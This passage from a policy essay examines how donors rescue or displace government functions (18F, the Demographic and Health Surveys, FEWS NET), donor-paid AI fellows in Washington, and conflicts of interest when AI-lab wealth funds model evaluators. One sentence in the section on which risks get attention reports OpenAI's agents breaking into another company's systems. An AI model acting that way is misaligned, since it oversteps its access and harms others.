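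In 18F's *Interrupted projects*, former staff write that they had no time to hand over their work. One project was meant to speed up environmental permits, which was also a stated aim of the administration. The new team that took it over had to leave other projects and learn what 18F already knew. Direct File had about 300,000 users in 2025, but the administration cancelled it that autumn. The former 18F staff are appealing against their dismissal, so they have an interest in showing that it did harm, but closing 18F overnight plainly left little time for a handover.

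Some of the team's knowledge probably remains in government. Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025) notes that 18F wrote technology guides and trained federal employees. In March 2026, former staff reported that many of them had found work with state and local governments, companies and non-profits (18F, 2026). By then the administration was trying to hire technologists again. Many former staff were still working on public technology, but the federal government had lost a team that already knew how to work together.

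### Health surveys and famine warnings

The American government funded the Demographic and Health Surveys and the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) from their start in the 1980s, so neither was a private project that a government later adopted. For the poorer countries they covered, the United States was the outside donor. When the United States cut both programmes in 2025, it was uncertain whether it would resume funding and whether those countries would pay instead.

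#### The surveys

The Demographic and Health Surveys collect data on subjects such as child deaths, vaccination and contraception. The US aid agency, USAID, paid an American company, ICF, to run them. In early 2025 the Trump administration cancelled ICF's five-year, $236.8 million contract, according to *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* (Jerving, 2026). Surveys were under way in 25 countries at the time.

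In July 2025 the Gates Foundation promised $39 million until June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. Together they come to about $15 million a year, less than a third of what the cancelled contract would have provided. Other donors and the countries themselves also pay for individual surveys.

The donors' rescue restored much of the survey programme. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the programme had released six new datasets in six months and had 15 surveys under way. But the rescue left out much of the work that helped governments learn to produce such data themselves. Abdel Ghany's *Written evidence* (2026) to the British parliament lists training for poorer countries and technical support among the activities that stopped.

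The surveys' future after June 2028 is uncertain. Some countries have found money for their own surveys, while others have delayed them. Jacob Adetunji of the Gates Foundation said in May that the effort had had limited success attracting more donors. He said the foundation was giving everyone three years to find a lasting solution, but added, "I don't really know what the result will be." A United Nations task force plans to propose long-term arrangements in March 2027.

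#### The famine warnings

FEWS NET forecasts food shortages about eight months ahead, so that governments and charities can send food before people starve. It cost USAID about $64 million in 2024, according to Michigan Public (2025). The company that managed it received an order to stop work on 27 January 2025, and the FEWS NET website went offline two days later. The US Geological Survey put up a limited site in the meantime, but Gulf Times' *World hunger monitor faces large gap after US aid cuts* quotes the site's manager as saying it was "in no way a replacement".

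The American government itself restarted FEWS NET. Some work resumed in April, and the website returned at the end of June. Tanya Boudreau, who leads its analysis team, said in Michigan Public's *In 1985, famine led to Live Aid and a U.S. alert plan* (2025) that it had lost very few people and that many had continued to monitor hunger informally. This made the restart much faster, because a new recruit needs about six months of training.

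The recovery did not last. By August 2026 FEWS NET had stopped reporting on Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen, and had published nothing on Gaza since the previous autumn. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official, suspected that the administration did not want a record of the damage from its aid cuts. The State Department said coverage depended on need, policy priorities and cost. After the Rockefeller Foundation and others objected, the department promised to resume reporting on the three countries in September, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026).

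On 26 November, Reuters' *US famine monitor to halt reporting as funding shortfall hits staff* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said FEWS NET would stop reporting for lack of money. FEWS NET, which the government had restored, was now closer to stopping than the surveys that donors had rescued.

FEWS NET and CAISI show that a government can keep an office open while restricting what it publishes, which staff counts and budgets would not reveal. Food agencies can turn to the UN's hunger monitoring, but that system depends on the cooperation of the countries it assesses, and Ethiopia expelled it in 2021. The apparent substitute may therefore be least available where people need it most.

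### Rescue or cheaper abandonment

Public ownership doesn't guarantee that a function will last. The Office of Technology Assessment and 18F were publicly funded from the start and had seemingly permanent homes in government, but politicians closed both. A donor that takes over an abandoned function may keep it going until a more sympathetic government takes office, but may also weaken the pressure to reverse the cut.

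Suppose a government closes a service. If donors do nothing, there is a 50% chance that the government restores it permanently after one year and a 50% chance that it never does. Over ten years, the public can then expect an average of 4.5 years of service from the government. If donors instead run the service for the first three years, the outcome depends on how likely the government is to take it back when they leave.

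| Scenario | Average years of service | Average years run by government |
|---|---|---|
| No rescue | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Rescue, 60% chance of return | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Rescue, 40% chance of return | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Rescue, 20% chance of return | 4.4 | 1.4 |

In this example, the rescue provides more years of service if the chance of return is above about 21%, but it increases the government's own provision only if that chance is above 64%. Between those two values, the rescue helps users while crowding out government.

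The rescue could raise or lower the chance that government funding returns. Mark Mather of PRB, an American research organisation, told the May meeting on the surveys that government money is most likely to come back if the cost is documented, the infrastructure is ready and there is political will. A donor can provide the first two by keeping good accounts and an experienced team, but political will is harder to preserve.

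Officials might also cut a programme more readily if they expect a philanthropist to rescue it. That is unlikely to explain the cut to the surveys, because the administration cancelled nearly half of USAID's multi-year awards at about the same time and the Gates Foundation was caught off guard. But the next government that wants to cut such a programme will know that the surveys were rescued.

#### What would tell them apart

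The US government restarted FEWS NET, which no donor had taken over, but not the surveys, which donors rescued. FEWS NET was already returning in April 2025, three months before the Gates grant, while the surveys were still waiting for money. This timing suggests that the government would probably not have rescued the surveys soon, even without Gates. It also had its own reason to restart FEWS NET, because famine warnings help it decide how much food to buy from American farmers and where to send it.

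The surveys allow a better comparison because only some of the affected countries got emergency money. The cut interrupted work in 25 countries, and the emergency money supports fewer than 15 priority countries. If the governments that got no help were more likely to pay for their own surveys, that would be a sign of displacement. But the donors may have chosen countries that were poorer or closer to finishing their surveys, so researchers would need to compare countries with similar incomes whose surveys were at a similar stage.

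Researchers could also compare the programmes donors rescued with ones they seriously considered but couldn't afford. If governments later restored the unrescued programmes more often, the rescues probably made it easier for governments to walk away. If governments restored the rescued ones more often, keeping staff and data together may have helped. The comparison would need foundations' records of rejected proposals, because donors presumably rescue the programmes they value most, and governments may value the same ones.

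The end of the Gates grant in June 2028 will also be informative, but not decisive. If no government pays by then, the rescue may have weakened the pressure on them to pay, or they may never have intended to. Their internal budget requests might show which explanation is right.

Donors to AI safety may face this choice if a government closes its testing institute. They could quickly hire many of its staff and maintain its software, but they could not replace its access to classified information. Or they could pay the staff to remain available while the testing service stays visibly closed, which would keep a restart possible without hiding the loss. But new models would go untested in the meantime, which brings back the Samaritan's dilemma.

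## Who decides what the expertise is for

A donor who pays the former staff of a closed institute also gets a say in what they work on. Donors can influence the direction of a thriving institute too, though less visibly. Suppose a testing agency has 20 staff, with 10 studying whether AI systems treat benefit claimants fairly and 10 studying whether people could lose control of AI agents. Donors then offer free tests, trained fellows and conferences, all about loss of control. The agency grows to 26 staff, of whom 20 work on loss of control and 6 on fairness to claimants.

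By the measures used so far, the donors have crowded in six posts. But they may also have displaced a public priority, because four fewer people now work on a subject the government had chosen for itself. This change doesn't show up in the budget or the headcount.

Ministers might also have had good reasons for the change, such as an alarming result from the free tests. A government that changes its mind after seeing evidence is still deciding for itself. Donors have displaced its judgment only if it would have chosen differently had it received equally good help on both subjects.

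This kind of displacement partly trades off against the loss of public money. In the earlier budget model, officials responded to a gift of 10 by moving their own money until testing had the 20% share they wanted. If they had been unable to move it, testing would have kept its 20 and gained the donors' 10, or 27% of the combined 110, and the donors' preference would have prevailed. A government that can shift its money freely therefore keeps control of its priorities, even though donors take over part of its testing. Expertise is harder to shift than money, because an agency can't quickly retrain a specialist in deceptive models to work on benefit claims. Donated staff are therefore more likely than cash to shift the agency toward the donor's priorities.

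### Reich's argument

Reich and Berger also argued about the power of donors in the July conversation where they discussed Ransohoff's estimates. Coefficient Giving funds Asterisk, the magazine that hosted and published the conversation, although Asterisk says it keeps full editorial control. Reich was on the board of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, when Coefficient's predecessor split off from it.

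His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Large-scale giving turns private wealth into public influence, so it is a form of power.
2. In a democracy, people who hold power owe the public a justification. Big donors deserve scrutiny, and good intentions don't exempt them.
3. Donors can justify their power by paying for long, risky experiments in solving social problems, which elections and markets seldom reward.
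4. A successful experiment gives a donor evidence but no right to impose the result. The donor should present it to the public, often through a legislature, which can adopt or reject it.

To illustrate the first premise, Reich imagines Bill Gates watching a documentary about a foreign school curriculum while he exercises, then piloting it in the United States. Reich says he also has ideas about schools while exercising, but not the money to try them. He adds that taxpayers subsidise large gifts, so donors can't treat them as a purely private matter. The subsidy strengthens his case, but the case doesn't depend on it, because a donor who gave up every tax deduction would have nearly as much influence.

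The fourth premise is the hardest for donors to satisfy. Rockefeller's farm agent program eventually satisfied it, when Congress voted for a public service and refused to let his foundation keep paying. California's SB 53 also satisfied it, since elected legislators passed the law that a donor-funded group had campaigned for. It is less clear whether fellowships do. Each congressional office chooses its own fellow, but no legislature has voted on whether donors should pay for a large share of its AI advisers.

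Reich also warned that the more a philanthropist tries to change policy or build state capacity, the greater "the danger of becoming a plutocratic force", meaning one that helps the rich to rule. By that standard, crowding in, where donors strengthen government, can be more dangerous than parallel provision. A donor who funds a laboratory outside the state leaves the state's powers unchanged, while one who helps build a regulator influences a body that can fine companies.

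He didn't conclude that donors should stay away from government. He spoke well of Pahlka's Recoding America Fund because it tries to repair public institutions and needs a legislature or the public to accept its proposals. He would prefer such donors to support core democratic values rather than partisan projects.

### Berger's replies

For Berger, someone who gives $100 to charity is acting on a personal view of what is good, and a billionaire's giving is broadly the same kind of act. He finds Reich's view of the state "almost imperial" because it seems to require a public justification for everything and leaves too little room for personal freedom.

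This reply is a stronger defence of the right to give than of the influence that large gifts bring. A person who gives METR $100 can't affect which models it tests. But Coefficient provides nearly all of Epoch AI's donations, so Coefficient's view of what is worth measuring matters a great deal, even if it never instructs Epoch. Berger himself accepts that the tax rules favour the rich. Donors in the top bracket get a large subsidy, while people who don't itemise their deductions get none.

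His second reply is about people whom elections and markets neglect. The people who would benefit most from a malaria vaccine can't vote in American elections and have little money to attract drug companies. New housing helps people who haven't yet moved to a city and so can't vote there. He told Smith that philanthropy should take on "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical case but may never win majority support.

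Reich answered that his theory concerns democratic states and doesn't carry over easily to global giving. But he thought a poor country still needs a capable government for a lasting solution, and that philanthropy may be "a worthy Band-Aid" until it has one.

Berger's second reply applies less well to AI safety than to malaria. If an AI system caused a catastrophe in the United States, its victims would include American voters, who can demand protection now. The reply still has some force, because neither foreigners affected by American AI nor future generations can vote in American elections. But a better explanation for American politicians' neglect of the subject is that the danger seemed distant and speculative. Reich also wants donors to act in that situation. He and Berger therefore disagree mostly about what donors to AI safety should do once legislators are paying attention, as they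 have been since at least 2023.

### Donor-paid fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute. According to his article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the three senators leading the Senate majority leader's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

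Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a specific policy interest, or draft legislation or brief members of Congress on subjects where their backers could gain. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Critics thought a licensing system would protect both companies from smaller rivals.

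Stretton's rule would be hard to reconcile with most privately funded fellowships, since donors normally pay for expertise in subjects they care about. Congress would have to pay for the fellows itself or do without them. David Skaggs, the longtime chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked only for full disclosure of where fellows come from.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme doesn't pursue policy goals, test applicants' beliefs about AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. Some of its fellows worked on subjects far from AI catastrophe, and one helped run the government's free Covid test programme. He also said that fellowships weren't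 a long-term solution and that government needed permanent in-house capacity.

Horizon's rule should stop a donor from buying a clause in a bill, but a donor can still influence which subjects have plenty of advisers. A funder that cares about AI and biotechnology will pay for fellows in AI and biotechnology, and an office that wants free help with housing policy will have to find it elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even when Horizon's founders were working as its consultants. He called the idea that it acted for financial gain "misguided", and argued that rules on the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. OpenAI's chief executive had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed it.

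#### Cruz's letters

In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to four federal agencies about secondees. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* says the government can use such staff with "zero transparency", because agencies don't have to report the assignments to the federal personnel office.

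Cruz's letter to the Commerce Department, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, asked who had done the work required by President Biden's executive order on AI. The order had given agencies more than 100 tasks. They had completed every task due within 180 days but had hired only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz suggested that the answer "may be" secondees. A few lines later he wrote more definitely that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside".

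The letter supports that claim mainly with press reports, including Bordelon's. Other writers also restated Bordelon's findings in stronger terms. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, wrote that the Politico article revealed that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". These later accounts repeat the original evidence, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

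In his letter, Cruz also complained that the Commerce Department hadn't said how many AI staff it already had, which made its requests for new posts hard to judge. The department had asked Congress for 33 more posts at NIST for AI research, standards and testing. The letter doesn't show that NIST lost any posts over this, but it shows how undisclosed outside staff, or the suspicion of them, can give a legislator a reason to hesitate to approve permanent staff.

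In September, Cruz also asked RAND to explain its part in drafting the executive order, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) describes his request that the Justice Department investigate whether foreign groups had broken the law on registering as foreign agents. He singled out the British-based Centre for the Governance of AI. All these letters are requests for information or an investigation, and none establishes wrongdoing.

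#### Placement and influence

A later Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also found two fellows whose profiles on Horizon's site mention work on export controls, which many effective altruists support. Both received offers to stay in government.

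| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Donors paid for fellows in offices that worked on AI policy | Strong: Horizon lists placements and several offices confirmed theirs |
| Some fellows worked on policies that effective altruists favour | Horizon's profiles show this for export controls |
| The funder selected fellows for their views | Disputed: a 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the programme would consider people who shared its interests in catastrophic risk, but also that it valued ideological diversity |
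| A fellow changed a particular bill | Unproven: Senator Jim Banks, who had a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill on chip exports, and his office didn't say whether the fellow had helped |
| Policy would have been different without donor-paid staff | Nobody has tested this |

The case of Ben Buchanan, whose salary the government repaid, comes closest to showing influence. Jason Matheny, who had founded the Georgetown centre where Buchanan worked, brought him into the White House. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the controls, but that doesn't show that the company had originally asked for them. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The newspaper cautioned that donors often support people who already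 agree with them.

If Open Philanthropy influenced chip policy through Buchanan, it probably did so years earlier, by funding the centre where he worked. Such influence can last much longer than a fellowship, and conflict-of-interest rules rarely cover it. Universities and think tanks have always influenced governments this way, so it would be odd to object only when the subject is AI.

Researchers could learn more by comparing offices that hosted a Horizon fellow with offices that interviewed fellows but failed to recruit one. If the host offices went on to introduce more bills on catastrophic risk, the fellows probably made a difference. Comparing host offices with all other offices would be misleading, because an office that asks for an AI fellow is already interested in AI.

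### Which risks get attention

Critics have a stronger case about legislators' attention than about fellows' loyalties. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Politico that Congress gets "one shot" at a technology before it moves on. If donors persuade Congress to use that chance to address extinction risk, it may do nothing about biased systems already in use. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said people with the opposing view were better organised and better funded than her allies.

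Politico's best evidence of this wider influence concerned RAND, to which Open Philanthropy gave more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. That April, RAND's Jeff Alstott emailed contacts a licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the proposal wasn't final and that no funder influences RAND's conclusions. Alstott later testified at a public Senate hearing, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had reinforced his own fear of AI. The hearing was better than the email by Reich's fourth premise, because other people could hear Alstott's argument and answer it.

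Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the wider field's priorities to a small community that was close to its major donors from early on. They contrast AI safety, which concentrated on technical problems that few voters knew about, with the climate movement, which presented climate change as a social problem and won mass support. Critics have called AI safety a "near-monoculture". But Campos and Schiff also find that AI ethics has been unusually successful in policy, and that most government documents on AI have long sections on it. Concern about catastrophic risk clearly hasn't displaced other concerns from the policy agenda, although writing a section of a strategy document costs a government much less than employing a team of testers.

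In 2023 Venkatasubramanian called the focus on catastrophic risk "speculative science fiction", a criticism that has held up poorly. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, so a government would be unwise to treat loss of control as a distraction. But being right about a danger doesn't give donors the authority to decide how much public effort it deserves compared with fraud or discrimination.

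Coefficient has admitted that it holds a concentrated share of AI safety funding, and has asked other funders to "correct our blind spots". Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, that in 2025 Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than her and Moskovitz, across all its causes. Raising money from others makes Coefficient less dependent on the couple but may not bring in many new opinions, because donors who follow Coefficient's advice will fund much the same work.

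### Money from the companies under test

Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, but the next wave of AI safety money will come largely from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the evaluators test. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for roughly 13% of the giving Manifund expects in 2026.

If a damaging evaluation reduced Anthropic's value by 1%, its founders' pledges of about $90 billion would lose about $900 million in value, nearly half of what Manifund expects all funders to give to AI safety in 2026. A charity that expects gifts from Anthropic's staff therefore has a reason to hope the company's shares do well, even if it owns none. The loss to any one charity would be small, and no honest evaluator would hide a finding to avoid it.

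Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes how Anthropic's employees may end up funding the non-profits that review the company. In February 2026 Anthropic's revised safety policy called for independent reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, noted elsewhere that Anthropic's employees could be "a major source of donations" for the kinds of non-profit that might do the reviewing. The philosopher Leif Wenar told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks.

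The money could also influence which organisations exist, even if it doesn't change their findings. Transformer expects Anthropic's staff to give to groups that test models or write practical safety rules, and much less to groups that want to stop development, such as PauseAI. Even if every evaluator is honest, evaluators as a group could then neglect the question of whether a company should be building a model at all.

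Employees' motives vary, however. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, raised $7.5 million, partly from people who work at those companies. Its founder, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, told The Decoder that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Employees worried about their own company may well want a strict auditor.

#### If valuations fall

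Suppose an evaluator spends $40 million a year and gets 60% of it from donors whose wealth is in AI shares. If the shares lose half their value and the donors keep giving the same proportion of their wealth, the evaluator's income falls by $12 million, or 30%. A reserve of one year's spending would cover the gap for a little over three years. Without a reserve, the evaluator would have to lay off staff while struggling AI companies were under pressure to cut their safety teams.

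Donors can also reduce the risk by selling shares early and investing the proceeds outside AI. In 2025, Moskovitz instead moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. He can't profit from it personally, but the charity still has more to give away if Anthropic does well.

Some organisations remember the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, when promised grants disappeared and bankruptcy lawyers reclaimed some of the money already paid. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project and has written about Anthropic's expected donations, told Transformer that gifts from legitimately earned shares wouldn't be reclaimed, even if the whole industry collapsed. An evaluator could therefore keep what it had received, but would be unwise to hire people before pledged money arrived.

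#### Safeguards

METR now has one of the strictest rules on donations in the field and has tightened it over time. Barnes, who founded METR, once said in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual lab employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. By March 2026 METR was refusing money from AI company executives and from people it worked with on major risk decisions, and it told Transformer that it was even stricter in practice. METR's current ban covers donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

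That wording seems to leave a gap. An Anthropic employee could give to a pooled fund such as Longview's, whose managers might then choose METR. The employee would not have directed the money to METR, but METR would still depend on it. METR could close the gap by asking each fund how much of its money comes from people at AI companies and refusing that share. It would have to give up more money as AI wealth replaces older fortunes.

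The rule also doesn't cover free use of the companies' models, which the companies can stop providing at any time. Barnes herself listed this free use as a conflicting incentive.

Other organisations are less strict. Epoch AI takes paid work from some of the companies it tracks. Transformer reported that the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the older research institute MIRI had no published policy on gifts from lab employees. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* presents FAR.AI's diverse funding as protecting its independence. Diverse funding protects against a single demanding donor, but not against a fall in AI shares that affects many donors at once.

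### Company fees and public money

Evaluators could avoid relying on donors by charging the companies they test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, generally asks for market-rate fees. Under Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the fee can't depend on the result, companies under evaluation can't make separate grants or investments, and staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on its evaluation.

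These rules deal with the crudest forms of pressure, but the company still chooses its evaluator and can choose another next time. If three firms offer equally good tests and one is known for gentle reports, that firm will probably get more work. Apollo mentions the danger of a "race to the bottom" in quality.

The pressure would ease if someone other than the developer wanted the audit. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports Brundage's view that AI companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". The Decoder adds that insurers and business customers could demand audits even without a law. An insurer loses money if an evaluator misses a serious fault, so it has a reason to prefer strict evaluators. It has less reason to care about harm that nobody can claim for, which may include the largest catastrophes. A government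 could also charge every large developer a levy and assign the evaluators itself.

AI companies can also try to influence the people who set public budgets. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in contributions from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. That amount would fund the American testing centre for 18 years at its current appropriation. The contributions don't all support the same policies, since Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who support AI safety regulation. But legislators on either side of that issue may be indebted to a company whose models a public agency will test.

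An evaluator could combine donations, fees and public contracts so that no single source could control it. This mix would protect it if an offended donor or minister cut its funding. The mix would help less in a crash, when AI donors, corporate clients and a government short of tax revenue might all cut back at once.

Public money has one advantage over the other two. If citizens think an agency spends too much on loss of control and too little on discrimination, they can press their representatives to change its budget and vote against those who refuse. People who disagree with Coefficient's priorities can only try to persuade it or find another donor.
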